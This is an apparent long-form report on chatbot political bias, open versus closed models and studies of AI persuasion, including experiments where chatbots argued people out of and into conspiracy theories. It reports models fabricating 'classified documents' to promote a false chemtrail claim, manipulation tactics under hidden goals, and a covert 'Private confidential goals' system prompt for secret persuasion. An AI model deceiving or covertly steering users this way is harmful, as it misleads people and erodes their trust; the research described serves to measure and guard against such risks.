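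Other tests give different rankings. A study by the company Forum AI, reported in The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), found that Grok's biased answers leaned mainly to the right, while those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left. Anthropic's own test of older models, summarised in eWeek's *Anthropic*, scored Grok 4 at 96 percent for even-handedness and GPT-5 at 89 percent. The results depend heavily on the questions and on what the tester counts as neutral. Most evidence supports a modest left lean in several leading chatbots, smaller than the complaint alleges but large enough to explain why conservatives notice it.

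### Decentralised AI

Stokes objects that a "small handful of unelected people" at AI companies are choosing a chatbot's values for billions of others. He belongs to what he calls the "open-source, decentralized AI camp", which wants AI that people can run on their own laptops or phones and alter to suit their values. If training a chatbot is like choosing a canon, such AI would let a church or a school choose its own. Stokes also thinks that when the largest companies warn about powerful AI in the wrong hands, they are seeking rules that would shut out competitors.

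How much control this gives people depends on what a developer releases. If a model is open-weight, its weights (the numbers that determine its responses) are public. People can run it, write its system prompt and train it further, but they may not know what data it learned from. If a model is fully open by GSA's definition, they can also inspect the training data and code.

Many safety researchers want limits on releasing the most capable models in this way. A company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off a user who seeks help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and can correct a dangerous fault for everyone at once. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can train the model to stop refusing such requests, and nobody can recall the copies. The researchers worry that a single malicious user might cause a disaster. Stokes worries less about this, partly because he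 does not believe superintelligence is coming.

Supporters of open models can reply that these limits would strengthen the companies that distrustful people fear most. If only a handful of firms may run the best models, everyone else must accept the instructions those firms write. *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, notes that users or hosting services can decide the system prompt for DeepSeek's models because the Chinese company publishes its weights. An employee's 3:15 a.m. change to a company's system prompt would not affect someone running a separate copy.

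This is a strong reply to fears about instructions but a weaker one to fears about training. DeepSeek's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 70 percent of its answers to the Post's questions, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Downloading the model would not remove that lean. A user could retrain it, but would have to notice the problem first. Most people would also rather open an app than run a model themselves, and whoever runs the app can steer them too. Open models also help outside propagandists, who can give a model hidden political instructions without any company watching.

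The two sides could compromise if a model can be a good everyday adviser without being capable enough to help cause a catastrophe. Governments could then restrict only the most powerful models and leave the rest open. But people will want the best adviser available. Stokes's own company uses Anthropic's Claude, a closed model, for work it would once have given to teams of junior programmers.

### Publishing the instructions

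Both sides have reason to support disclosure, even if they still disagree about open models. The AI Futures Project wants companies to publish their system prompts and model specs, and governments to consider requiring it. Its forecasters worry about present-day advertising and political bias, and about a future superintelligence secretly ordered to obey its company's chief executive. Under Trump's order, companies can disclose the same documents to be open about political judgments.

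By November 2025, xAI and Anthropic were publishing their chatbots' system prompts, while OpenAI, Google and Meta were not publishing those of their leading models, according to the Future of Life Institute. However, OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less published their specs.

A published prompt is useful only if it is the one the chatbot receives. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages, which were later attributed to a passage in its prompt about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this passage did not appear in the published history of Grok's prompts. He blamed xAI's practice of updating the public copy by hand and recommended automating the updates.

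The AI Futures Project expects company law to deter outright lies, and wants legal protection for employees who expose them. It would let companies black out dangerous details, such as information about making bombs, if they explain why. People who distrust regulators and courts may not find this reassuring. But they can check some of a chatbot's behaviour themselves, because the Post and its LessWrong critic both published their test code.

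## Chatbots that argue people out of conspiracy theories, or into them

A chatbot's owner can change what it tells people without changing what they believe. Since 2024, psychologists have tested whether chatbots can change belief in conspiracy theories, first by having them argue against a theory that a person believed, and later by having them argue for one. The earlier experiments recruited people who already believed in a secret plot, so their participants resemble the audiences of populist broadcasters and preachers more than those in most persuasion research do. The later experiments give those audiences a new reason for suspicion, because the same model was about as effective at increasing belief in a conspiracy theory as at reducing it.

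### The first experiments

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand analysed conversations between OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and 2,190 Americans who believed in conspiracy theories. Each participant described a theory and their evidence for it. The AI condensed the theory into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers gave the model the participant's reasons and told it to "very effectively persuade" the person to stop believing the theory. The conversation had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. A comparison group talked to the AI about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

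Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) reprints a chatbot's conversation with a participant who thought aliens had appeared at a Miami shopping mall. "Why would every cop in Miami show up for a non-weapon juvenile fight?" the participant asked. The chatbot answered that police often send many officers before they know how serious an incident is, and that videos can mislead. The participant eventually agreed that it was perhaps "just an overblown altercation", and their belief in the theory fell from 78 to 12.

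The chatbot could not establish what had happened at the mall. But it offered ordinary explanations for details that had seemed suspicious, which was enough to show that those details were weak evidence of aliens. One of its arguments, that the lack of official acknowledgement counted against the theory, was poor because anyone who suspects a cover-up expects officials to stay silent.

Belief fell more among people who discussed their theory than in the comparison group, by 16.8 points in the first of the two main studies and 12.3 points in the second. The often-quoted figure of 20 percent comes from the drop in belief relative to its starting level, which was about a fifth in both studies, and not from the share of believers who gave up their theory. In the first study, 27 percent of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the comparison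 group. The researchers contacted the first study's participants again after 10 days and two months and found no significant change since the conversation, although about a third had dropped out by the second follow-up.

A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. A few participants named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments, and the AI did not significantly reduce their belief. They made up only 1.2 percent of cases, so this is weak evidence that the method leaves belief in true conspiracies intact.

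In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested the method on beliefs more deeply rooted in prejudice. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, published their study of 1,224 Americans. A conversation with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced belief by 13.1 points more than a conversation about working from home. Telling people that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, without giving any counterarguments, reduced belief much less. The effect of the conversation was smaller among the quarter of participants who believed most strongly in antisemitic theories overall. The researchers estimated that about half of the effect remained a month later.

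### Which part of the conversation matters

People might have changed their minds because the AI seemed impartial or polite, or because its long replies wore them down. *Just the Facts*, a follow-up to the 2024 paper by the same researchers, tested these explanations by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. It covers two experiments with 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. The first had 1,290 participants and compared eight versions of the conversation.

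| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the original method) | 10.9 |
| Told the AI to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| Told the AI to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Left participants' own evidence out of the statement they rated | 13.3 |
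| Asked for the first rating before participants set out their evidence in detail | 10.3 |
| Told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Removing the facts and arguments was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the AI still said the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people who doubted the official account of 9/11 to think about the victims. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. When asked what had persuaded them, most people whose belief had fallen mentioned facts and logic.

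Belief fell just as much when the sentence that people rated stated only the theory, without their reasons for believing it. This dealt with a possible flaw in the original method. The sentence had often included those reasons, so a lower rating might have meant only that people had dropped a bad reason.

The experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points or more, over half the original effect, so politeness or apparent neutrality might still contribute slightly. The gap between 10.9 points and the 9.1 points among people who knew the AI's aim could be chance, or knowing the aim may have slightly weakened the effect.

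In the second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, a conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, a single message written for the participant by 11.8, and an unrelated conversation by 1.4. Most of the effect does not depend on talking back and forth. The researchers suggest that humans might do as well if they had comparable evidence, though few people could answer such a wide range of theories without preparation.

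### When people think they are talking to a human

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told participants they were talking to either an AI or an "expert". Both groups talked to GPT-4o. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points on average, and the label made no significant difference. In the "expert" group, 45 percent later described their partner in terms that showed they thought it was human, while 21 percent suspected an AI.

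*AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) quotes Boissin's caution that this "does not mean that source effects never matter". *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) later found a source effect. American and British people with negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines discussed a theory about the pandemic with Claude Sonnet 4. Belief fell by 7 points among those who knew they were talking to an AI, and by nearly twice as much among those who thought they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker.

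These vaccine sceptics saw the AI as less neutral than the supposed human and more threatening to their freedom to decide. Ballot and colleagues think health matters more to people personally, and the public may have grown warier of chatbots since the earlier study. They also excluded 87 people who doubted their partner was human, which may have left a more trusting group and exaggerated the difference.

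### Whether the method reaches distrustful people

Distrust weakens the method, but it still works. In the 2024 experiments, belief fell further among people who trusted AI and institutions more, but it still fell by roughly 10 points among those with the least trust in AI. But distrust can grow, which would make such chatbots less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that warning people that ChatGPT was biased against their party cut its effect on economic misconceptions by 28 percent.

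All of these participants had agreed to join paid online studies. The researchers also put a public version, DebunkBot, on a website that invites visitors to test their beliefs against an AI. Costello told American University that about 65,000 people had tried it. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) examined who finished the conversation during DebunkBot's first few months. Of those who stated a political allegiance, 68 percent were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and 11.5 percent were on the Republican side. More of them had a doctorate than had only a high school diploma.

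About a third of visitors asked the researchers not to use their data. Dollman regretted this, because people wary enough to refuse are the ones researchers most want to study. Among the rest, 61 percent became less certain of the theory they had described and 17 percent became more certain. The site had no comparison group, and some visitors were plainly joking, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the method works. They do suggest that a website called DebunkBot mainly attracts people who are already comfortable with experts.

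### The same model arguing for conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, asked 2,724 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They randomly assigned each person to a GPT-4o chatbot that argued for or against the theory. In the first of three experiments, they used a version of the model with weakened safeguards and allowed it to lie. In the second, they gave the standard model the same instructions. In the third, they told the standard model to use only accurate information.

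| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened safeguards | 13.7 | 12.1 |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard, told to be accurate | 4.8 | 11.2 |

In the first two experiments, the average effects of arguing for and against a conspiracy theory did not differ significantly. OpenAI's standard safeguards made no detectable difference either, since the ordinary model promoted a conspiracy theory just as readily when told to. In the first experiment, though, 16 percent of people shifted by 40 points or more when the chatbot argued against a theory, compared with 8 percent when it argued in favour.

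One participant was 49 percent sure that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The chatbot supported this false claim with supposed "classified documents" and independent laboratory tests, and the participant's confidence rose to 99 percent. By then the participant was writing that "we need to stand up to people in power", expressing the kind of suspicion that populist broadcasters encourage.

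People also preferred the chatbot that misled them. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the one arguing against the theory. They also thought it gave them more new information and was more collaborative. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the misleading one. This may be partly because people had chosen a theory they found somewhat believable, so the chatbot that supported it was agreeing with them. They rated the two chatbots about equally unbiased, so someone who relied on whether a chatbot seemed fair could not have told which one they were talking to.

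The researchers then told everyone who had talked to the misleading chatbot that it might have deceived them, and gave them a second conversation in which an AI corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 17.7 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. This shows that people can recover from a misleading conversation if somebody tells them about the deception straight away, which probably wouldn't happen outside an experiment. Because the researchers corrected everyone, the study also cannot show whether the new beliefs would have lasted for two months, as the doubts did in 2024.

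The instruction to be accurate cut the rise in belief by more than half while leaving the chatbot about as good at arguing against theories. This was partly because the model did not promote the theory as asked in about 15 percent of conversations. In some of these, it began by supporting the theory but ended up arguing against it as it laid out the facts. When it did comply, it could still mislead people with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, which Costello, Pelrine and colleagues call "paltering". A fact-checker who examined each statement separately would find nothing false. A chatbot's owner who wanted to deceive people could also leave the instruction out.

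### Who chooses the beliefs to correct

Participants in the 2024 experiments chose which theory to discuss, but an OpenAI model judged whether each belief counted as a conspiracy theory, and the researchers' instructions had the AI argue against any that did. DebunkBot's instructions also called the user's belief "epistemically fraught" before the user had argued for it. When Dollman tried the site with the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan, the AI argued against it. American intelligence agencies have disagreed about that theory, so a person who suspects that "conspiracy theory" is a label for inconvenient questions would have some reason to in this case.

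In the 2024 paper, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked GPT-4 Turbo to write petitions opposing each participant's theory. For someone who thought the government was hiding aliens, it wrote one calling for more government transparency about aliens. They considered this useless for their purposes because it "plays into the conspiracy theory", and they dropped the petitions from their analysis. Dropping them was reasonable for the experiment, but plenty of people who don't believe in aliens would sign such a petition. A system that tried to correct conspiracy beliefs across a whole country could easily discourage people from asking for openness.

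Costello, Pennycook and Rand suggest that search engines could answer searches about conspiracy theories with AI-written summaries, and that AI accounts could reply to people who post such theories on social media. Those people would not have volunteered to hear from an AI. In May 2025, Grok also brought up a political claim with people who had not asked about it. Accurate replies from a labelled account would be far better than what Grok did, but someone would still have to decide which posts to answer. Ballot and colleagues think these chatbots could be useful in public health, but they also worry that people talk every day to models "accountable only to the corporations owning them".

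Telling people that a chatbot aims to change their minds removes the objection that its persuasion is hidden. According to *Just the Facts*, the researchers in the original experiments told participants they would be talking to a neutral AI, but had instructed it to change their minds. This was hidden persuasion, even if almost everything the AI said was true. It counts as manipulation under some definitions but not others, like the supposedly neutral chatbot that promotes a local tax with true statements. Participants had at least agreed to take part in research, and the researchers debriefed them afterwards.

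The later results make this secrecy hard to defend outside a laboratory. Announcing the aim did not clearly weaken the effect, and an AI told only to inform people was as persuasive as one told to persuade them. It is still tempting to hide that the chatbot is an AI, however, because the vaccine sceptics changed their minds more when they thought it was human.

A chatbot that announces its aim and keeps to accurate facts comes much closer to honest persuasion. A lawyer presents only one side, but the jury knows this and also hears the other. Someone who knows that a chatbot is arguing for one conclusion can ask what it has left out, or ask another chatbot for the opposing case. That would be a sensible use of the technology for a distrustful person. It resembles one that Costello recommends in Bittel's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*, where he suggests that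 people use it on their own beliefs, for "finding blind spots".

Rabb and colleagues recognise that believers might see a debunking chatbot as part of the plot, and suggest being open about its goals and instructions. The way the chatbot is presented could undermine that openness. Costello remarked to Dollman that an "EagleChat" version of the site might appeal more to a certain crowd. It might well attract conservatives who would never visit DebunkBot, but unless the site said plainly who ran it and what it was for, visitors who later learned that the same researchers were behind the patriotic name would have a real example of the deception they had feared.

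## What researchers have measured of open and hidden AI persuasion

Researchers arranged and paid for the conversations in which chatbots changed people's minds about conspiracy theories. Many critics of AI fear instead a chatbot that persuades people during everyday use without their noticing. In 2026 researchers measured both open and hidden persuasion. Chatbots that argued openly persuaded people more than champion debaters and professional fundraisers did, but one that slipped its arguments into ordinary conversations over eight weeks had very little effect.

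### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

Google DeepMind tested manipulation in nine studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Akbulut and colleagues gave the company's Gemini 3 Pro model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a government policy, and participants discussed the subject with it for at least five rounds. The researchers told the model either to use manipulative tactics or to pursue the goal without deceiving people or inventing misinformation. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead of using a chatbot.

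The studies covered public policy, finance and health. Before and after the conversation, people gave their opinion of a policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. Afterwards, they could act on their choice, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment to try the supplement. The researchers invented the funds, supplements and groups behind the petitions.

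Akbulut and colleagues measured separately how often the model tried to manipulate people and how much people changed. For the first measure, another AI model searched the public policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and attacks on an out-group. It found at least one tactic in 30.3 percent of replies from the model with instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent of replies from the model without them.

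| Subject | Chatbots compared with the cards | Effect of telling the model to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions changed beliefs more | No significant difference |
| Finance | Both versions changed beliefs more | Strengthened existing views more, but reversed no more of them |
| Health | Mixed; the version without such instructions strengthened existing views less than the cards did | Reversed more views |

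On public policy, more than tripling the number of manipulative replies produced no detectable gain in persuasion. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the model's most common tactics, yet people were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations that contained them. Attacks on an out-group were associated with more belief change. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

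The results also varied by country. Indian participants differed from British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and Americans differed from each other in only 5 of 14. In the policy and health studies, Indian participants were more likely to act on their choice, even though the conversations strengthened their beliefs less. Findings about American audiences may therefore not hold in other countries.

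The studies do not show how much of the persuasion was manipulation. The comparison group read cards instead of talking to an honest chatbot, so some of the effect may come from simply having a conversation. The 8.8 percent figure also does not estimate how often everyday chatbots manipulate people, because even the milder version had a hidden goal. In the company's own summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

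### Whether persuasion counts as a severe risk

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. For manipulation, the concern is a model that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

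Google's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires staff to test new models for early signs of such abilities. If a model reaches a critical level, they must judge that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level before releasing it to the public. They may consider whether other companies' models are equally capable and have few safeguards, since Google's release would then add little risk. That reasoning is sound for one company, but if every company followed it, none would have to strengthen its safeguards before the others did.

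Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reports that the model in Akbulut and colleagues' studies was more persuasive than material that did not use generative AI, but not significantly more persuasive than earlier models. It stayed below the level that would have prompted a closer look. Google calls its manipulation threshold exploratory. The threshold concerns outsiders who misuse the company's models, so it offers little reassurance to someone who suspects that Google itself will slant the answers.

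In April 2025, OpenAI made the opposite choice and dropped persuasion from the dangers it tracks. It had previously assessed its models for persuasion, and its highest danger level described a model that could convince "almost anyone" to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. A second list, of dangers that need more research, includes nuclear weapons but not persuasion.

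In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not meet its criteria for a tracked risk, without explaining which ones it failed. A tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. The company added that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole, such as ways of showing where content came from. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations of misuse.

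Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected reactions to the update for Fortune. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects manipulated media, called the change a mistake "given the increasing persuasive power" of language models. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research organisations, said persuasion could be extremely dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, and people living under authoritarian governments. But a safety researcher at another organisation, who asked not to be named, thought it reasonable to rely on OpenAI's terms of service. He said persuasion was hard to test before release and a vaguer threat than a chemical attack.

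In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) criticized the condition that harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. He argued that a society can usually correct a harm after it starts, but people persuaded by an AI may not want to correct anything, and might even believe the AI's assurance that it is not very persuasive. This is a good argument about a system that can convince almost anyone of almost anything, but it is weaker for current models, which have large effects in some settings but are far less persuasive than such a system.

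OpenAI's position makes sense if the list is meant to single out possible catastrophes. It also makes the public rely on the company's own rules and its willingness to enforce them, which distrustful audiences doubt. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave risks less priority just as their systems seemed close to posing them.

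Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI that uses subliminal or manipulative techniques or exploits people's vulnerabilities, but only where this causes or is likely to cause "significant harm", as Akbulut and colleagues point out. The word "subliminal" recalls the advertising scare of the 1950s, and the ban seems to address the fear of mind control. It is less clear how far the ban applies to politics, because a chatbot that nudged millions of people slightly towards one economic policy might not significantly harm any of them, even if it changed the result of a vote.

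Akbulut and colleagues deliberately looked for smaller harms than the law covers, because inflicting serious harm in an experiment would be unethical. They also argue that slight harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society. The EU's rules on testing caused a similar dispute. Goldman and Kahn reported that in April 2025 some members of the European Parliament worried that a draft code of practice made it voluntary for companies to test whether their models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy.

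### AI against expert persuaders

OpenAI's critics were right that models were becoming more persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments comparing how well several leading models and people persuaded 6,923 online survey participants. In the experiments on opinion, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

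The researchers gave the human persuaders considerable help. They held a tournament among 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the best tenth to face the AI. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who helped choose the policies and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The best human persuaders could win £1,000. Forty-three of the debaters came back for two coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

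| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to humans, depending on which group of humans they talked to.

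The AI wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the coached debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the debaters vanished, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of such claims closely predicted how far opinions moved.

The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well. People also had almost no sense of when they were hearing falsehoods, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was nearly unrelated to whether people thought it had lied or made things up. This makes it hard to classify what the AI was doing. Offering facts is the standard example of honest persuasion, but if claims arrive faster than anyone can weigh them and some are false, the listener's judgment plays a smaller part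 than it appears to.

In the last experiment, the AI's advantage extended to raising money. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. However, the experiment took place in text, so the canvassers couldn't use their voices or faces to persuade.

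Most of the effect on opinions wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, and 2,782 of them re-rated the policies. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A single conversation can evidently still have a small effect months later, but keeping millions of people persuaded would require repeated conversations.

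### Petitions and campaign videos

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can persuade people to act, which opinion ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 do not show. They asked 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom to talk with an AI about one of eight real petitions, on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to another website, entered their name and email address, and submitted the form. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

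Models told to focus on information about the issue changed opinions the most but gained the fewest petition signatures. Signing rose mainly among people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mainly among people who did not. Much of the AI's success with petitions therefore came from getting supporters to act, which is a real form of political power but does not require controlling anyone's beliefs.

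Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with political campaigns' usual methods in two experiments with 19,145 people on American policy questions. In the first, some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower tuition fees at state colleges. Others discussed the proposal with a chatbot. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3 on average.

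The researchers had planned a second comparison, on the minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. They instead used an estimate from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. The chatbots again had the larger effect, 13.6 points compared with 5.9.

These figures compare a clip of less than a minute with a conversation in which the chatbot typically wrote more than 600 words, so the video may have been more persuasive per minute of attention. A campaign can also show its video to people who never asked to see it, whereas people have to be willing to talk to a chatbot.

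Claude models were the most persuasive in both experiments and Grok the least. Focusing on information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but OpenAI's models less persuasive, which suggests that the number of facts does not explain everything. The chatbots followed Chen and colleagues' instruction to persuade in every conversation of the first experiment, and in the second a Claude model refused once. OpenAI bans the use of its products to manipulate political views, but its models evidently did not refuse to argue for one side of a policy. That may be reasonable, since argument is not always manipulation, but it means that a campaign could have obtained the same arguments on request.

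### Eight weeks with a hidden persuader

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the subject and paid people to discuss it. Velez and colleagues set out to learn what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and it has a secret political aim. They wanted to test a subtler version of the Grok incident of May 2025.

The researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice conversations and image generation, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. People who already had a favourite chatbot could bring over a summary of their preferences so the new one would suit them from the start. Everyone first used the service for four weeks without hidden persuasion, to become familiar with it. Then, in August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

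- **Hidden persuasion (1,422 people):** for eight weeks, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the person's existing view of universal basic income.
- **Open persuasion (632 people):** the chatbot had no such instructions for eight weeks, but in the final survey these people had one conversation with a chatbot that argued against their view.
- **No persuasion (1,106 people):** the chatbot had no such instructions, and the conversation in the final survey was about autumn.

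Universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment from the government to everyone. Velez and colleagues picked it because few Americans have firm opinions on it and because it can come up naturally in talk about jobs, money or automation. An AI company might also want to promote it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, chairs a non-profit organisation that has studied such payments as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

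The secret instructions were in the system prompt, under the heading "Private confidential goals". The chatbot was to look for a suitable moment to mention in passing that basic income was one idea under discussion, then add a sentence or two for or against it. It was to do this at most once per conversation, and only if the subject fit. The researchers had tested different wordings on real opening messages from the first four weeks to find one that raised the subject often without seeming forced.

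After eight weeks, people in the hidden persuasion group had moved towards the chatbot's side by about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale (0.034 standard deviations). One open conversation moved people about ten times as much, by half a point (0.36 standard deviations).

The researchers also estimated how people would have voted in a ballot on a basic income of $1,500 a month. Open persuasion would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. Hidden persuasion would have shifted it by about one point, with an uncertainty range from 1.6 points in the opposite direction to 3.7 points in the intended one. Hidden persuasion's effect on the more sensitive five-point scale was only just statistically significant, so its true effect may be close to zero.

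This comparison slightly understates the effect of hidden persuasion, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, when it was strongest, whereas someone in the other group might have last read about basic income weeks before the survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for hidden persuasion within the previous 24 hours, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations, nearly three times the overall hidden effect but still less than a third of the effect of an open conversation.

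### Why the chatbot had so few chances

The researchers had expected almost everyone in the hidden persuasion group to see basic income mentioned at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. To encourage conversations about money, they then added an economics story to the daily news summary and a list of suggested topics to the home page in all three groups. By the end, 60 percent had seen at least one mention. With the other 40 percent, no natural opening for the chatbot to make its case came up in eight weeks, even though the researchers were paying people to hold at least ten conversations a week.

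People mostly use chatbots for things other than politics. Only 1.8 percent of conversations on the service concerned economic problems, and another 4.5 percent dealt with everyday matters of money and work. Immigration came up in 0.3 percent and abortion in 0.04 percent, so an owner with an agenda on either would have had far fewer chances to promote it. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4 percent of its conversations with the hidden persuasion group. Velez and colleagues cite similar figures from Anthropic for its own users. About half a percent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 were about elections or voting, although the midterms were only weeks away.

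An owner could order the chatbot to bring up politics more often, but users would then catch it more easily, as they caught Grok. Even with the restrained version, people in the hidden persuasion group suspected the chatbot of being biased or trying to persuade them slightly more than the comparison group did, by about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences are too small to mean that most people noticed, but they would give a company with competitors some reason to worry.

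The rarity of the chatbot's arguments explains only part of the small effect. Even among people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its side, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many chances to persuade them were no more persuaded than others. In a typical conversation where the subject arose, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. This brevity kept the persuasion hidden but probably also weakened it.

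### What this does to the idea of unnoticed mind control

Asking people whether they feel free cannot test Joe Allen's claim about planted desires. The eight-week experiment comes closer because it does not depend on whether people felt anything. If the hidden arguments had changed what people wanted, the group that received them would have ended up with noticeably different opinions from the other groups. The difference was tiny, even though the researchers had chosen a subject on which opinions should be easy to change.

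This is strong evidence against the most dramatic version of the fear, that a company could reprogram its users with a few secret lines of instruction. The largest effects in these experiments came from long arguments about a single subject, which people could see were arguments. This suggests that, contrary to the popular view, a government or company that wanted to change minds would do better to get people into such conversations than to hide a sentence in a recipe.

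But hidden persuasion can work when the conversation is already about the right subject. In the third week, before the main experiment began, Velez and colleagues asked people to discuss social media with the chatbot. They had secretly instructed it to present social media favourably to some people and to give the rest a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, and some of the shift remained three weeks later. The conversation resembles the open experiments in that the researchers paid people to have it, but it also resembles what happens whenever someone asks a chatbot a question and trusts it to be neutral.

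Steering by a chatbot's owner is therefore most worrying when people raise the question themselves. Someone who asks which candidate to support or which medicine is safer has removed the obstacle that defeated the basic income campaign. According to the Anthropic figures, requests for voting advice made up only about 0.01 percent of American conversations with Claude. Questions about money, health and what to buy are presumably much more common, and an owner may have more to gain from slanting the answers. Jeff Kinley's worry about people trusting a biased chatbot fits this evidence much better than the idea of planted desires.

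### One issue, eight weeks and a billion users

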